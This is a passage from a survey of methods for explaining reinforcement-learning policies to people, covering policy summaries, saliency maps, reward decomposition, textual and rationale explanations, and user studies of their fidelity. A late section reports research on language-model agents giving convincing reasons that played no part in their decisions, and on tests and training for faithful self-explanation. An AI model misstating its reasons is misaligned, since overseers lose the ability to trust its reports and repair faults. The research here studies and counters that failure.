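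Researchers can measure the fidelity of a selection of clips by training an imitator on the clips alone and counting how often it agrees with the original policy in situations outside them. Huber and colleagues describe methods that choose clips by how well an imitator can reconstruct the policy from them. Earlier studies found that these summaries are more helpful to people predicting an agent's actions when the imitator learns from examples as people do. However, people may learn differently in different contexts, so a selection that works for one imitator may not work for every viewer.

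In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) address the missing situations by steering the agent into a wider range of states than it would reach by itself and showing how it behaves there. In their user study, this improved people's scores on one of two tasks that involved judging agents. The method would help with an agent like the one Marton and colleagues trained to cross a room of lava, because clips from its training would have shown only successes.

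This seems to me the right kind of reply to the selection problem, though it doesn't remove it.

Someone still has to choose which unfamiliar states to show, and showing a failure in a state the robot will never encounter can mislead viewers as much as showing five easy successes.

### Highlighting the inputs behind a decision

Clips show what an agent does but not which parts of the screen it reacts to. A saliency map shows those parts for a single decision, as a heat map of feature attributions.

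A common method is to change part of the input and see how much the output changes. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that controls a tank in a simple strategy game. They removed a tank from the scene, turned a large fort into a small one, or changed a fort's health by 30 percent. If s′ is the altered state, the brightness of the altered object is based on

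|Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)|

If weakening one fort lowers the expected return of an attack from 40 to 25, the fort's value is 15. If changing another fort's health shifts the estimate by only 2, that fort appears much darker.

Huber and colleagues instead divided the score of the chosen action among the neurons that contributed to it, working backwards layer by layer to the pixels. If the score is 10 and two neurons made positive contributions of 6 and 2, they receive proportional shares of 7.5 and 2.5. In most of the layers that process the image, however, the largest contributor receives everything, so the final map highlights a small area.

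No comparison between participants with and without these maps showed a statistically significant difference. The closest to significance were the rise from 54 to 65 percent with random clips (p = 0.062) and, with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, an improvement in participants' written descriptions of the agents (p = 0.088). The descriptions improved mainly because participants noticed that the agents paid most attention to the area around Pac-Man, which is hard to learn from clips alone.

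Most participants who had the maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers. Some people in the pilot studies misread the maps. They thought an agent was good when the highlights were spread across the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, but it hadn't yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

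*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also reports little benefit from saliency maps, in this case ones that highlighted whole objects. The maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do. Results varied greatly between trials, so the maps may help in some situations but not others.

### Testing stories told from saliency maps

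A saliency map doesn't explain why an area matters, so people supply their own explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

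Atrey and colleagues recommend dividing each claim based on a saliency map into the objects that are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. Atrey and colleagues used versions of Atari games that let them move objects and edit the score. Blurring pixels, by contrast, creates images that the game could never produce, and the network's output for those images may be meaningless.

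Atrey and colleagues first tested a popular explanation of how agents play *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is salient on saliency maps, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But it became less salient when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and more salient when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

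The second test used *Amidar*, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

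The third test examined whether enemies in *Amidar* were more salient when they were close to the player, as they had seemed to be during play. That impression had suggested that the agent had learned to recognise and avoid nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

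These results are stronger evidence against the stories than against the saliency maps. The *Breakout* network may have responded to a tunnel in one place and not in another, in which case the map was accurate and "it aims at tunnels" was an unjustified generalisation. In *Amidar*, the maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how. The experiments covered only two games and one way of training agents, so they can't show how often such stories fail. They support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and test those hypotheses in other ways.

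Huber and colleagues later checked whether their maps reflected what the network had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that stays the same when the weights are replaced can't depend on what those weights had learned. Across 1,000 game states, the maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those in the last layers, which turn the processed image into a value for each action. The maps therefore do little to distinguish the reasons for one action from those for another. This may partly explain why they helped people so little, since someone who asks why Pac-Man went left instead of right needs that distinction.

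### Splitting the expected return

Reward decomposition is more direct about the reasons for a choice. The designer divides the reward into named parts, such as progress and damage, and the agent learns a separate estimate of future return for each part. For an action a in state s,

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

where Q꜀ is the expected return from part c. The agent takes the action with the highest total, and a person sees the parts as a bar chart.

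Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route past a staircase or a longer one around it:

| Route | Speed | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the staircase | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| Around it | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The robot slightly prefers the longer route because it gives up 3 points of speed to avoid an expected loss of 4 points from falling. Readers can see the preference from the totals, but they need the parts to see this trade-off.

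During training, each estimate moves a little towards the reward the agent has just received for that part plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

Q꜀(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q꜀(s, a) + α(R꜀ + γQ꜀(s′, a′))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, R꜀ is the latest reward for part c, and a′ is the agent's next action. In Anderson and colleagues' version, the agent normally chooses a′ by its total value, so the speed estimate is the speed the agent expects while also trying to avoid falls.

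In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested these charts in two online studies. After screening, the study of simulated motorway driving had 127 participants and the study of Pac-Man had 159. The agents had different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

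As in Huber and colleagues' study, participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Half saw video clips, and the other half saw still images with reward bars. The bars significantly improved participants' answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly only in the Pac-Man study, and only among participants who didn't see the bars. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was no better overall than showing the bars for random moments.

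Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars appeared to help when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both HIGHLIGHTS moments and reward bars judged this agent's preferences correctly 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for random moments with bars, 26 percent for HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars and 18 percent for random clips without bars. But in a similar comparison for a Pac-Man agent, no group scored above 31 percent. Guessing among the three possible answers would have scored 33 percent.

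The task favoured reward bars because participants answered questions about the agent's priorities, which the bars display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why HIGHLIGHTS added so little. A task that required people to predict the agent's route might have favoured clips. People who saw the bars gave better answers than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips but weren't more confident or more satisfied, so asking users which explanation they liked would not have revealed the difference.

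The study also shows why a list of rewards can't replace the bars. One Pac-Man agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it prioritized normal pills because the maze has so many that they dominate the expected return.

Reward bars have high fidelity in one respect, because they show the numbers that the agent adds up to choose its action. But the agent must have learned separate estimates from the start, so explaining an existing network this way would require training a new one, which might behave differently. The estimates can also be wrong about what will happen. Anderson and colleagues' agent expected heavy losses from damaging friendly forts, although after training it never seemed to attack them when it had another option. It had learned these estimates while still taking occasional random actions, some of which did hit friendly forts.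 The bars showed this error faithfully, but only eight of the study's 124 participants showed that they had understood it, and all eight had seen the bars.

### Saliency maps and reward bars together

Anderson and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in a laboratory, with participants who had no background in AI. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. In each of 14 situations, participants predicted which object the tank would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received, so the explanations could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

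People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). When each explanation was analysed separately, reward bars had a significant benefit (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The explanations also drew attention to different things. Most people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score had seen reward bars, while most who noticed that it became reckless when about to die had seen saliency maps.

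The predictions were much less encouraging. In three of the 14 situations, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this from the enemy's low health alone. A participant with both explanations predicted incorrectly after trying to combine the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets.

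People given both explanations had 24 reward bars on the screen, each with five saliency maps. They also saw four times as many rows of saliency maps as the group with maps alone, so the study can't separate the effect of combining two kinds of explanation from the effect of the extra maps. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps.

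In four other situations, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. Reward bars seemed most useful when the agent did something counterintuitive. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. In the hardest of these cases, only a few predicted otherwise, and most of them had seen the bars.

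No group improved over the 14 situations. Many people with reward bars tried to predict the agent's action by imagining its next bar chart, and people with bars alone mentioned the current state of the game less often than the other groups. They may have been learning to read the charts and so watching the game less closely. This would fit their better descriptions, since the bars made the agent's general aims clear without showing which target it would choose next.

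Huber and colleagues point out that studies like Anderson and colleagues' also select which states to show, whether or not the researchers consider that selection part of the explanation. The 14 situations in Anderson and colleagues' study were all either real decisions between several targets or unusual cases with only one. Saliency maps might have done worse with 14 routine situations.

### Examples that correct a learner's mistakes

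Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, which shows everyone the same clips, demonstration teaching selects examples based on what they would teach a particular learner, then tests whether that learner has understood. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes a version for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of moves and the number of muddy squares crossed. The learner has to work out the weights.

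Each demonstration rules out some of them. Suppose every move costs a taxi 1 point and every muddy square costs an unknown extra amount m. The taxi takes a route of six moves when it could have taken four moves and crossed one muddy square. If it chose the cheaper route, then 6 ≤ 4 + m, so m must be at least 2. If it crosses mud elsewhere to save four moves, m can be at most 4. The general form of this condition is

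w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights and μ* and μ count the features along the route shown and along an alternative.

A program keeps many guesses about the reward weights the learner may believe the robot uses. After each demonstration, it treats the guesses that fit as more likely. It then asks the learner to draw the robot's route in a new setting. If the learner's route goes through mud to save two moves, the program infers that they think the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two moves. It can then show the robot taking the longer route around the mud.

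Narayan added a technique from mathematics teaching, in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. All participants saw the same fixed series of demonstrations for two robots. In the tests between demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's route, another predicted it and explained their reasoning, and a third explained what was wrong with an incorrect route and then corrected it. The incorrect routes were based on the most common mistakes in an earlier study, such as underestimating the penalty for mud. Anyone who answered incorrectly then saw the right route.

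Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later. None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes, in how serious their mistakes were, in how much they felt they had learned or in how demanding they found the task. The two groups that wrote explanations gave more correct answers in the second test than in the first, while the other group gave fewer. Narayan's abstract presents this as an improvement in retention, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59). The study provides little evidence of a benefit, though with only eight to twelve people per group in the second test, it could easily have missed one.

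The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 reasoned mainly about the costs and benefits of different features, as the teaching method assumes people do. Two mostly copied what they had seen, and the others restated the task, described how confident they felt or gave no clear type of reason. Those who reasoned about costs and benefits also tended to predict the robots' routes better.

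The fidelity of this method depends on the robot as well as the learner. The taxi follows the best route for its reward, so a learner who has worked out the weights can predict what it will do in a new place. A neural network that has learned imperfectly may take routes that aren't optimal under any set of weights. The inequalities could then contradict one another, or lead a learner to weights that explain the demonstrations but don't predict what the network does elsewhere.

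## Explaining a policy in words

People who watch clips of an agent or read its reward bars often sum up what they learn in a sentence, such as "it avoids the stairs because it might fall". A program can also produce that sentence directly. Most people can read it without training, but a sentence the program made up reads as well as one it derived from the policy. Methods for explaining policies in words differ mainly in how tightly the policy constrains the wording.

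### Filling in a template

Templates leave the least freedom in how an explanation is worded. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a template-based system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from human co-workers. It works with controllers that use hand-written logic, tables or neural networks, and is intended partly to help non-experts find faults.

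The system uses a record of states and actions. An engineer defines predicates, which are yes-or-no facts with names people understand. For the delivery robot, these might be "the door is closed", "I am carrying a parcel" and "my battery is low". If someone asks when the robot waits, the system collects every combination of facts in which the robot waited. Suppose these are the four combinations with a closed door. When two combinations differ in only one fact, the system merges them and drops that fact. Repeated merging removes the facts about the parcel and the battery, and a template turns the remaining fact into "I wait when the door is closed".

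Every word of this sentence comes from the record or the engineer, and the sentence covers every recorded wait, but the robot may sometimes have done something else when the door was closed. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* that readers may assume the same action always follows from the same condition.

They also found that the method sometimes produces no explanation. With only "low" and "high" for position and velocity, the mountain car has four combinations. If position is divided at −0.5 and velocity at zero, the controller of Kohler and colleagues pushes right in some states of each combination, so every fact drops out and no condition remains to put into words. Terra and colleagues got no explanation for their mountain-car network or for one that balanced a pole on a cart. An engineer could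 add more facts, but the work of merging grows roughly as 3ⁿ/n for n facts, which is about 5,900 for ten facts and 174 million for 20.

### Turning the text back into rules

Terra and colleagues look for frequent conditions instead. Their program sorts each input into levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", groups similar states in which the agent took the same action, and keeps the most common states in each group. A fact goes into the condition only if all the remaining states share it. The program then fills in a template to produce the explanation. It uses a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, only to translate the user's question into a database query. They also tried writing the explanation with three language models, but these left out some information and presented the rest imperfectly.

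Because the text has a fixed format, a program can turn it back into rules. It gives each pair of a condition and an action the weight

weight = (times the agent took the action under the condition) / (times the condition occurred)

Suppose the text lists "position is low and velocity is low" under both "push left" and "push right". If the agent pushed left in 60 of 100 such states and right in the other 40, the rules select "push left". In a state that fits no condition, the rules use the nearest condition. Researchers can then score the text's fidelity by measuring the rules' agreement with the agent and their return, as for any other surrogate.

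| Task | Same action as the agent | Return with the rules in control |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 74.0% | 14.7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 49.0% | −35.3 |
| Mountain car | 81.8% | −76.8 |
| Tilting phone antennas | 78.2% | not run |

These are averages over several settings, with two levels for each input. Terra and colleagues scaled the returns so that the largest absolute value in each task is 100. For the mountain car, −100 means never reaching the flag. The pole result is poor, since guessing between the two actions would be right half the time. Terra and colleagues think the rules failed on the pole and the spacecraft because a few wrong actions in critical states were enough to ruin a run.

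The text for the mountain car improved with more levels. With two levels and the best of the other settings, it matched the agent in 87.9 percent of states, but only 62.7 percent when each of the three actions counted equally. A text that described both pushes well and almost never predicted "no push" would get about 62.7 percent on the second measure. With five levels, both figures were 91.6 percent. Adjusting the thresholds raised agreement to 92.8 percent and the return to −63.2, so the text contained enough information to get the car to the flag in at least some runs.

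As with trees, the most faithful text wasn't always the best controller. In the antenna task, one text matched the agent 80.2 percent of the time and earned 5.05 out of 10 when run as rules. Another matched it only 70.4 percent of the time but earned 5.44, close to the agent's 5.54.

The scores measure how well a program can use the text, and the program has information that a reader may lack: the exact threshold behind "low", how often each action followed each condition, and which condition is nearest when none fits. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who calls a signal-quality reading "high" above 13 decibels. Moving the threshold to 10 may separate the agent's actions better and so raise the fidelity score, but the expert would then misread the word "high". A forward simulation test, in which people predict the agent's actions from the same text, would show how much of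 the measured fidelity holds for human readers.

Leaving out rare states also raised average agreement, from 63.1 percent when the program kept every state in a group to 67.4 percent when it kept the most common 70 percent. A single unusual state can remove a fact from the condition, so including every state makes the text vaguer. Terra and colleagues think the rare states are probably outliers. That may be right for these tasks, but the delivery robot's staircases would also be rare, so the explanation could omit them.

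### Describing a path through a tree

A language model can write much more natural explanations than a template can, but something has to tie them to the policy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil the policy into a decision tree, extract the path that leads to the agent's action, and give that path to a language model with a description of the task and a few sample explanations.

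Their main test is a simulated disaster in a grid of 20 rooms, where a medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble that may hide them. Under one policy, called Search, the agents explore every room before doing anything else. Under another, Rescue, they clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them. Under a third, they ignore both and follow a fixed route. The researchers wrote these policies by hand so they would know the true reason for each action. The results might be worse for a trained network, which may not have such a clear strategy.

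Fidelity can already be lost between the policy and the tree. The trees chose the same action as the policy 83 to 100 percent of the time in the disaster task, 78 percent in Pac-Man, and 75 percent in a task of finding a red ball. The system writes an explanation only when the two agree. This stops it from justifying an action that the agent didn't take, but the user gets no explanation in about a quarter of the states in the ball task. The tree and the policy can also choose the same action for different reasons. For example, the tree might send the engineer east to clear rubble when the policy sends it east to explore.

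Reducing the tree to a single path removes branches that will matter a moment later. When an agent following Rescue was about to reach its goal, the language model GPT-4 correctly predicted its next action from the explanation only 40 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 85 percent in other situations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path, which contains the tests that led to the current action but seldom enough information to work out the next one.

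Turning the path into prose involves the most guesswork. One of the samples given to the language model has a path of 32 conditions, mostly about where the agents are not and which rooms have no rubble. A human expert wrote only that the engineer is moving east because there is rubble two rooms away and the engineer seems to be looking for rubble. The expert left out the rubble in another room, which is also in the path. The path doesn't include a goal, so the expert had to infer one.

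A language model makes the same kind of inference, but with its own biases. In some states, Search and Rescue lead to the same current action but different next actions. Without a path, GPT-4 tended to classify the agents' behaviour as Rescue. It never recognised Search in these ambiguous states without the path, but did so 90 percent of the time with it.

Zhang and colleagues graded explanations by hand, 20 for each situation. The last column gives the rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) from *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work.

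| Policy and situation | Right strategy | Right kind of goal | Right goal | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, far from goal | 70% | 75% | 75% | 12% |
| Rescue, about to reach goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 85% | 85% | 5% |
| Search, far from goal | 90% | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| Search, about to reach goal | 100% | 100% | 70% | 8% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 80% | 35% | 15% |

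The hallucination rates are much lower than the 12 to 60 percent that GPT-4 produced without information about the policy, but a low rate doesn't make the explanations correct. When the agents were exploring and still far from their goal, the explanations usually described them correctly as exploring but gave the wrong destination three times out of four. In that situation, they are unreliable for someone who needs to know which room the engineer is heading for.

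### Readers who could not spot the errors

In the 2025 study, 29 people, mostly students, predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, a description of the path filled in from a template, or prose from a language model that had seen examples of the agent's behaviour instead of a path. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the path-based explanations and a human expert's, although a study this small could have missed a difference.

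Participants also marked any statements they thought were wrong, but their marks had no significant relationship with the actual hallucinations (p = 0.61). Hallucinations also had no significant effect on participants' predictions, perhaps because many of the false details were irrelevant to the agent's next move. This is reassuring for people who only need to predict the agent's moves, but not for someone who wants to check its reasons.

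In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study, the 40 participants had no significant preference for path-based explanations over example-based ones. Some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much or more, because it could have been true of another policy. Hallucinations also made no significant difference to preferences, although about half of the example-based explanations contained some.

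Correct predictions can also come from a wrong explanation. After seeing examples of how the fixed-route agents behaved, GPT-4 predicted their next action correctly 65 percent of the time, but it never identified the reason for their behaviour. It had noticed that they moved north and south, and the edges of the grid ruled out some of the options. A forward simulation test alone would have suggested that GPT-4 understood the agents fairly well.

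Researchers have tried other ways to tie a language model's prose to a policy. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains a model to explain an agent's decision without seeing the decision, so that it can't just restate the action. *From Actions to Words* (2025) has a language model summarise whole policies and asks experts to check the points it makes. On average, the experts' judgements supported 82 percent of them. One unsupported point was that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". An expert probably couldn't confirm this by watching, since an agent that checks for walls and one that has learned a route around them may move in the same way. The 82 percent therefore measures agreement with what experts noticed, which is only indirect evidence about how the agent decides.

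### Reasons that a person might have given

Rationale generation has the loosest connection to the policy. *Rationalization* (2017), which introduced the idea, defines it as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) applied it to *Frogger*, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river.

In one study, 60 people played a game and explained their moves aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while software transcribed the player's reason, and players could correct the transcript. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. A neural network then learned to translate the state of the game and the latest action into a sentence, much as translation software learns from pairs of sentences in two languages. For a move to the right, one version of the network produced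 "I moved right to be more centered", followed by a statement that this gave it more time to react to cars.

That is a good reason for a person to move right. But the network has learned what people say about such moves, and its training doesn't reward it for identifying why the agent moved. If two agents made the same move in the same state for different reasons, the network would produce the same sentence for both. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales don't necessarily reveal the agent's real decision process, and they recommend adding other explanations when people need something more technical.

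Rationales are meant to be plausible. In one study, 128 people watched five moves and rated three rationales for each: one from the network, one chosen at random from the players' transcripts, and one that the researchers had picked as the best human explanation. Participants rated the network's rationales significantly higher than the random ones for how well they justified the move, how understandable and human they were, and how much confidence they gave in the character. They rated the best human explanations higher still.

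In a second study, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One was given only a 7-by-7 area around the frog, about as much as a learning agent needed to play well, and the other was given the whole board. People preferred the whole-board version's longer, more strategic rationales, by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent and by 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake. But an agent that sees only the small area can't have acted on a log at the far side of the river, so the whole-board version would be more likely to explain that agent's actions with reasons that could not be true.

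These studies couldn't test fidelity because the moves that people rated came from human players, so there was no learned policy for the rationales to match. The studies do show that people found the rationales convincing, and some of the comments show why that could be a problem. One participant wanted the detailed version from a robot that had made a mistake in order to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But a rationale contains a person's reasoning about a similar situation, so a repair based on it could miss the robot's actual fault.

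A faithful explanation can be implausible. The 32 conditions in the engineer's path accurately describe the tree's decision, but few people would find them convincing. A rationale can also convince nearly everyone and be unrelated to the policy, so ratings of trust or understanding can't replace a test of fidelity. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added a language model's text to charts that explained AI predictions and asked 128 people about the result. On five-point scales, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. The study concerned predictions, not policies, and did not measure whether people's understanding was correct, so the gain could come from better understanding or just from reassuring prose.

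### What words keep and what they leave out

Plausible sentences are popular partly because ordinary language can express some things better than other forms can. For the mountain car, one could write, "It backs up the left hill to get a run-up, because it can't drive straight to the flag." This gives a goal, contrasts the agent's choice with the one a viewer expected, and uses a concept most people already have. None of that is explicit in the controller's three equations. In the disaster task, a few words about exploring rooms before clearing rubble can distinguish two policies whose current actions are identical.

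The sentence leaves out the thresholds, such as the leftward speed at which the controller starts to push left near the valley floor. A writer can add these numbers, but each one makes the sentence more like the rule it was supposed to replace. Exceptions pose a similar problem, because "usually" indicates that they exist but doesn't help a reader recognise one.

Errors also tend to be harder to notice in prose. The tree of Marton and colleagues' lava-crossing agent had no test for the goal, so the agent's fault was visible. A language model asked to explain the same agent might write that it was heading for the exit, as a reader would expect, and the reader wouldn't see that the test was missing. The participants who couldn't find hallucinations had no tree to compare with the text.

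Numbers can restore some of the lost information. A sample explanation from Terra and colleagues includes a percentage after each condition, so a reader can see that one condition accounts for 19 percent and another for only 4. Zhang and colleagues' system could likewise show how often its tree disagrees with the policy, and indicate when it has withheld an explanation because of such a disagreement.

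### Reasons that language-model agents give for themselves

An agent that is itself a language model can describe its reasons without a separate program. However, it can give a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, so its explanation does not show that it knows why it acted.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation is faithful by changing one factor in the instructions and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose a delivery agent chooses the stairs, but switches to the lift when researchers remove a remark that the customer likes stairs. The remark influenced the decision, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The agent fails if it cites only the shorter distance, or if it cites a factor whose removal makes no difference. The paper also uses the test in training, rewarding a model when the factors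 it mentions are the ones that change its decision.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studies agents that have to decide whether to intervene, and looks at the reasoning they write before deciding. The researchers cut the reasoning short or replace it with neutral filler. If the decision stays the same, the agent probably didn't need what it wrote. One version of the training uses the reward

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

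where dep is 1 if finishing the reasoning changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision earns 1.3 if it depends on the completed reasoning and 1 otherwise. This rewards dependence on the text, but an agent could depend on its text and still misstate its reason. The researchers therefore also train probes, small programs that read information from the network's internal activity, and compare the type of intervention represented there with the type the agent states.

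The probes matter because of an objection that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that some tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, since they don't check whether the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation. The delivery agent could pass the test of removing remarks if it had separately learned to predict which remarks affect its choices. That would be enough for someone who wants to know what the agent will do when a remark changes, but not for someone who wants to repair the computation behind the choice.

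## How the form of an explanation affects understanding

A diagram, a program and a paragraph of text can describe the same policy exactly, yet people may not understand them equally well. Few experiments isolate this effect, because most change the content of an explanation along with its form. A clip of Pac-Man and a saliency map, for example, differ in both appearance and the information they contain about the agent. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) kept the content fixed and varied only the form.

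### One driving policy in four forms

Their agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Its policy was a full decision tree with three levels of tests, which makes seven tests and eight leaves. A person had written this tree for an earlier project, so the policy wasn't learned, but differentiable decision trees take the same form after conversion. Participants saw it in one of four forms:

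- a diagram of the tree;
- basic text, which a template produced from the tree;
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

All four explanations were sound (everything they stated about the policy was true) and complete (they left nothing out). Their fidelity was therefore perfect, so any difference in understanding had to come from their form.

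The 231 participants were paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, though it followed the same policy in both versions. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they predicted the car's next actions by choosing from five options, such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", and rated their confidence. They then answered the same four questions again, this time with an explanation. A final survey asked about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use.

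### Scoring predictions by confidence

One of the measures combines accuracy with confidence:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

The first sum covers the four answers given after the explanation, and the second covers the four given before it. For each answer, δ is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The confidence c runs from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident", in steps of 0.2. Here is how the score would work for an imaginary participant:

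| Clip | Before the explanation | Points | After the explanation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, slightly confident | 0.4 | right, very confident | 0.8 |
| 2 | wrong, very confident | −0.8 | right, moderately confident | 0.6 |
| 3 | wrong, moderately confident | −0.6 | wrong, slightly confident | −0.4 |
| 4 | right, moderately confident | 0.6 | right, very confident | 0.8 |
| Total | | −0.4 | | 1.8 |

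The score is 1.8 − (−0.4) = 2.2. Of this, 1.4 comes from the corrected answer on the second clip and 0.8 from changes in confidence.

A person can therefore score well without learning to predict anything. Someone who gets all four clips wrong both times, but goes from extremely confident to not confident at all, moves from −4 to −0.8 and scores 3.2. Realising that you don't understand a car is useful, but it is different from understanding the car. The researchers also counted correct answers, which is easier to interpret.

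### Trees for prediction, text for perceived usefulness

People with the tree did best on both measures. With the explanation available, they answered an estimated 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text (p < 0.001), and 1.14 more than people with the basic text (p < 0.01). Compared with people who had the simplified text, the confidence-weighted score was 2.5 points higher for people with the tree and 1.4 points higher for people with the program.

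The tree probably beat the simplified text because it lets readers easily ignore the branches that don't apply. After the first test, a reader can ignore half of the diagram, and after three tests they have the answer. In text, the same eight outcomes come one after another, and the reader has to find the relevant one. One participant complained that some sentences in the simplified text could have been combined. A program has the same branches as a tree, which may be why it also beat the simplified text, but many people can't read code. One participant said that the program made them "second guess" their initial choice, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task.

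In the survey, participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001), although it had helped them less with predictions. They also found the program harder to use than the other three forms.

This gap between what people prefer and what helps them is the study's best-known result, but the result is narrower than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people found "language-based" explanations more usable, but in the detailed results the only significant advantage of text over the tree is the higher usefulness rating for the simplified version. Text had no such advantage in ease of use or intention to use, and the form of the explanation had no significant effect on trust. The researchers also transformed the usefulness ratings before analysing them, so the size of the difference can't be read as points on the original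 scale.

### What experience and the crash changed

The tree had less of an advantage over text among people with little experience of computer science, and only 46 of the 231 participants reported any. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, puts the reduction at 1.01 questions relative to the simplified text and 1.04 relative to the basic text, nearly as large as the tree's overall leads of 1.26 and 1.14.

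Neither paper specifies which experience level those leads apply to. If they apply to the experienced participants, the tree's lead among the other participants was only about a quarter of a question over the simplified text and a tenth of a question over the basic text.

The statistics seem to support this reading. The lead over the simplified text has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.374. With nearly 60 people per form, an error that large would require scores to vary about as widely as a four-question test allows. It is much closer to the error expected from only the dozen or so experienced people who saw each form. The finding that trees help people predict may therefore apply mainly to people already comfortable with trees. Separate results for each level of experience would show whether it does.

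People with more experience saw less of an advantage in text over the program, in both usefulness and ease of use. Self-described visual and verbal learners did not differ significantly on any measure.

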